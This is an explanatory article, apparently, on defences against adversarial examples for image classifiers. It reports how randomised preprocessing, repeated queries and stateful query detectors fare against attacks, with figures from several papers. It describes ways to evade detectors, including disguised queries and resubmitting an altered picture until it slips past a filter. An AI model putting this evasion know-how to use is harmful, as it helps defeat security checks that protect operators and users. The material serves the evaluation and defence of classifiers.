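Cornelius also found a mistake in the original evaluation. The program had cropped every picture to its centre before classifying it, a step meant only for training, and the attacks hadn't been designed to account for this. Further tests showed that the cropping had contributed significantly to the robustness credited to SHIELD. The 2019 results exclude the cropping.

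### Random rounding of whole patches

Randomised vector quantisation, a defence proposed in 2023, rounds small patches of a picture instead of single pixels. It uses random noise to select a few representative patches from the picture, then alters each remaining patch according to the representatives it resembles. The classifier receives the altered picture.

In the designers' tests on photographs of house numbers, the patch version labelled 58% of the pictures correctly under a 20-step attack with changes of up to 8 levels. The best version that rounded single pixels labelled 47% correctly, and a network trained on adversarial examples 43%. On unaltered pictures, the patch version was right 89% of the time, compared with 94% for the undefended network.

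The designers report that the defence also remained effective against EOT and against an attack that replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation. They acknowledge that the defence obscures the gradients attackers rely on, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner treat as a reason to be suspicious of a defence.

Retraining the network on rounded pictures raised its accuracy against changes of 16 levels from about 42% to 81%, while the network trained on adversarial examples reached 22%. Such a large gain may mean that the attack was too weak, since 20 steps are few for averaging out the noise.

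### Why protection shrinks as accuracy recovers

Longer attacks can make EOT unnecessary, because each step sees a different draw and the errors average out along the way. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) revisited five defences that other researchers had broken with EOT, and attacked them with a single draw per step, using smaller steps or a different number of steps. These attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. One defence that had taken 30,000 slope calculations per picture to break now took 200.

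Rotating each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction gave no protection. An attack with fifty steps and one random angle per step succeeded on every picture, as did one with ten steps and five angles per step.

EOT did help against stronger randomness. When Gao's team added noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range, an attack using 100 steps with ten draws each produced the chosen wrong label 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an attack that used the same amount of computation on 1,000 steps with one draw each.

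A defender can add more randomness, but strong randomness also confuses the classifier, so the operator has to retrain it on randomly transformed pictures. Retraining makes the network give the same answer whatever the draw, which Gao and colleagues call invariance. If the network were perfectly invariant, the random step would have no effect on its answers, and so no effect on an attack.

They prove the trade-off in a small model where each "picture" is a single number x. In one class x averages 1, in the other it averages −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses the sign of x. The defence adds a random number that averages 1, which makes the sign test less accurate until the operator moves the cutoff to compensate. The operator can also classify many noisy copies of x and take a majority vote.

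Putting numbers into their formulas shows what the defence does. Here the added number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move x by 0.5:

| Version | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random number added | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Cutoff moved to compensate | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Majority vote over many copies | 84% | 82% | 69% |

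The middle column shows robustness as the paper defines it. Robustness rises when the defence is added, then falls as the operator recovers the lost accuracy, and the majority vote removes the rest of the gain. The final column shows that, in this example, the defence never increases the share of correct answers under attack. It raises the survival rate only by getting more answers wrong before the attack.

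Real networks behaved similarly. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that chains randomly chosen transformations, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Retraining brought accuracy on ordinary pictures back above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100%. With strong random noise, attacks aiming for a particular label almost never succeeded before retraining but succeeded far more often afterwards.

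These attackers all had the weights and knew the distribution. Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing makes attacks harder for someone who has few queries or doesn't know which transformations the service uses. A query-based attacker may be in that position, but could still identify the preprocessing from the service's answers and do the averaging offline, unless the operator keeps changing the range of transformations.

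### Attackers who simply try again

Fresh randomness also creates an opening that fixed preprocessing doesn't have. If a picture fools the service on some draws but not others, the attacker can keep sending it. When each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
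|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

An attacker can resubmit the same adversarial picture until a random draw lets it through. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs only one picture that works occasionally, and doesn't need scores, weights or a search.

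Researchers have compared randomised defences with fixed versions that draw the random choices once and reuse them for every query. A fixed version gets a given picture either always right or always wrong. The single draw will be unlucky for some pictures, but on average over many pictures, the fixed version does as well on every try as the randomised version does on its first. After that first try, the randomised version can only do worse.

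The team measured this on randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, then grouped the answers into votes. Under repeated attempts, fresh noise did worse than fixed noise at every vote size, including the 100 copies the method's designers had used. Larger votes were less affected because they leave less randomness in the answer.

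Researchers disagree about whether one lucky answer should count as a successful attack. *Stochastic Security* holds that an attack succeeds only if the average output F is wrong, which would rule out the Nag Factor by definition. That standard suits a service that averages many draws before it answers. If the service answers from a single draw, one wrong answer may be all the attacker needs, for instance to get a banned picture past a filter.

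Fixing the random choices would again give an attacker a lasting secret to learn. Lucas and colleagues therefore tested how much protection remained against an attacker with full access to the defence. For smoothing, fixed and fresh noise did equally well once the vote included about five noisy copies. For a defence that cleans up each picture with an energy-based model (a network that also scores how natural a picture looks), the fixed and fresh versions performed almost identically.

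DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating network, is harder to reconcile with Lucas and colleagues' broader claim that fixing the randomness doesn't reduce robustness. It labelled 88% of attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern, although most of the protection survived, as they stress. Alternating between two patterns brought accuracy to 83%, and three did as well as fresh noise. A little variation was evidently enough to disrupt the attack, so these results reflect the attack's weakness as much as the defence's strength.

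Removing the randomness also makes a defence easier to check, because a point-by-point search for adversarial examples is much harder to interpret when the answers change from one query to the next. The team searched small slices of the space around each picture in this way, looking for adversarial examples that slope-based attacks had missed. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All had hidden adversarial examples without removing many of them. The search found 95% of the vulnerable pictures, while one run of a standard slope-based attack found 63%.

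*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes that defences that don't use randomness in a principled way "rarely benefit from its addition". Smoothing, the main principled use, relies on fresh noise for a mathematical guarantee that no small change can alter the vote. Fixing the noise removes that guarantee. Lucas and colleagues also aim their advice at defences meant to withstand attackers who have the weights, and they cite earlier evidence that randomness does help against query-based attacks.

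### Adding random cropping to a stateful detector

Stateful detectors and fresh randomness should compensate for each other's weaknesses. To average out the randomness, an attacker must repeatedly query nearly the same picture, which is the pattern stateful detectors are designed to catch. Retrying requires exact duplicates, which are even easier to catch. AdvQDet, the neural-network detector of Wang and colleagues, returns the stored answer to the most similar earlier query, so a persistent attacker gets the same answer instead of one from a new random draw.

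In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) at Birmingham City University tested one such combination. They first re-tested three detectors that, according to their designers, OARS never or hardly ever defeated. All the attacks used the classifier's scores.

GWAD, which checks for patterns in the differences between consecutive queries, did worst. The unmodified Square attack beat it on 99.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures when it could change each pixel value by up to 13 levels, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries. GWAD's designers had used a budget based on L2 distance instead, which only 14.9% of the pictures met. But when Ali's team limited the changes to between two and three levels, 63.7% of the pictures were both misclassified and within that L2 budget.

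The detector from *Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA) also did much worse under an L∞ budget. Square succeeded against it 1% of the time under an L2 budget, and 32.5% of the time when each pixel value could change by up to 13 levels. A stronger version of Square reached 59.5% on the first run and 67.5% after four restarts. In both cases, QPA detected only about a fifth of the queries.

AdvQDet held up best. It flagged over 99% of the strengthened Square attack's queries, and that attack succeeded on 14% of 200 ImageNet pictures in one run. To improve on that result, Ali and colleagues designed DazzlePatch, which disguises each query by replacing the target picture's border with that of a different photograph. The finished adversarial example has the original border, so it stays within the perturbation budget. AdvQDet flagged only 41% of these queries on the first run.

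They then placed random resized cropping in front of AdvQDet. This cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it to full size. The table gives the share of pictures on which an attack had succeeded by the end of each stage. The budget grew as the restarts went on:

| Largest change per pixel value | Runs so far | Square, no cropping | DazzlePatch, no cropping | DazzlePatch, with cropping |
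|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (13 levels) | 1 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 23.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.07 (18 levels) | 16 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.09 (23 levels) | 22 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

Cropping reduced success by up to 26.5 percentage points (given in the paper as 26.5%), from 75.5% to 49.0%, a relative reduction of about a third. At the budget that AdvQDet's designers used, cropping reduced the share of pictures on which ten runs succeeded from 39.0% to 21.5%, a relative reduction of nearly half.

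Ten runs of the attack succeeded on 39% of the pictures. They would have succeeded on 91% if every picture had a 21% chance of being beaten in each run. Some pictures are evidently much harder to attack than others, and restarting helps little with those. Each restart also assumes that the operator has emptied the store since the last run. With daily resets, 22 runs would take about three weeks, whereas HSJA would have needed three years against Blacklight.

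The attack in the table was not adapted to the cropping. Ali and colleagues retuned it for one run at the smallest budget, giving it about seven times as many queries, a smaller central patch and more averaging. Its success rate rose from 11% to 17%, not far short of the 21% it reached without cropping. The increase was 12 pictures out of 200, so chance could account for some of it. They report no retuned result with restarts or a larger budget, where the 26.5-point reduction occurred, so that figure probably overstates how well cropping would work against an attacker who expected it.

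The comparison also leaves out Square against the cropped version. Square doesn't use borrowed borders, so cropping might hinder it less. Without cropping, its success rates were close to those of DazzlePatch with cropping at every stage. If cropping barely affected Square, an attacker could switch to it and achieve about the same success rates as in the last column.

It isn't clear that the randomness mattered, either. AdvQDet flagged 14 to 16 percentage points more queries with random cropping, which Ali and colleagues attribute to the crop removing some of the border and so exposing the part of the picture that stays the same. A fixed central crop would also remove the border, perhaps more reliably, and SHIELD had already gained much of its apparent strength from one. Testing a fixed crop would show how much of the benefit came from redrawing the crop each time.

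AdvQDet can work with cropped pictures because its network learned to recognise altered copies, but Blacklight can't because its pixel salt gives shifted pictures different hashes. An operator who wanted to combine cropping with Blacklight would have to give Blacklight the original picture and crop only the classifier's copy. The cropping would then make the classifier's answers noisier without helping Blacklight detect attacks.

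AdvQDet's tolerance for altered copies also causes false alarms. Ali and colleagues measured how often it matched a German traffic sign to one from a different class. At the looser of two settings, this happened to 91% of 30 km/h signs and 16% of stop signs. At the stricter setting, the rates were 32% and 0.5%, but 73% of 80 km/h signs still set off a false alarm. Because AdvQDet answers a match with the earlier picture's stored label, an honest user who sends a picture of one speed limit sign could get back the label for another.
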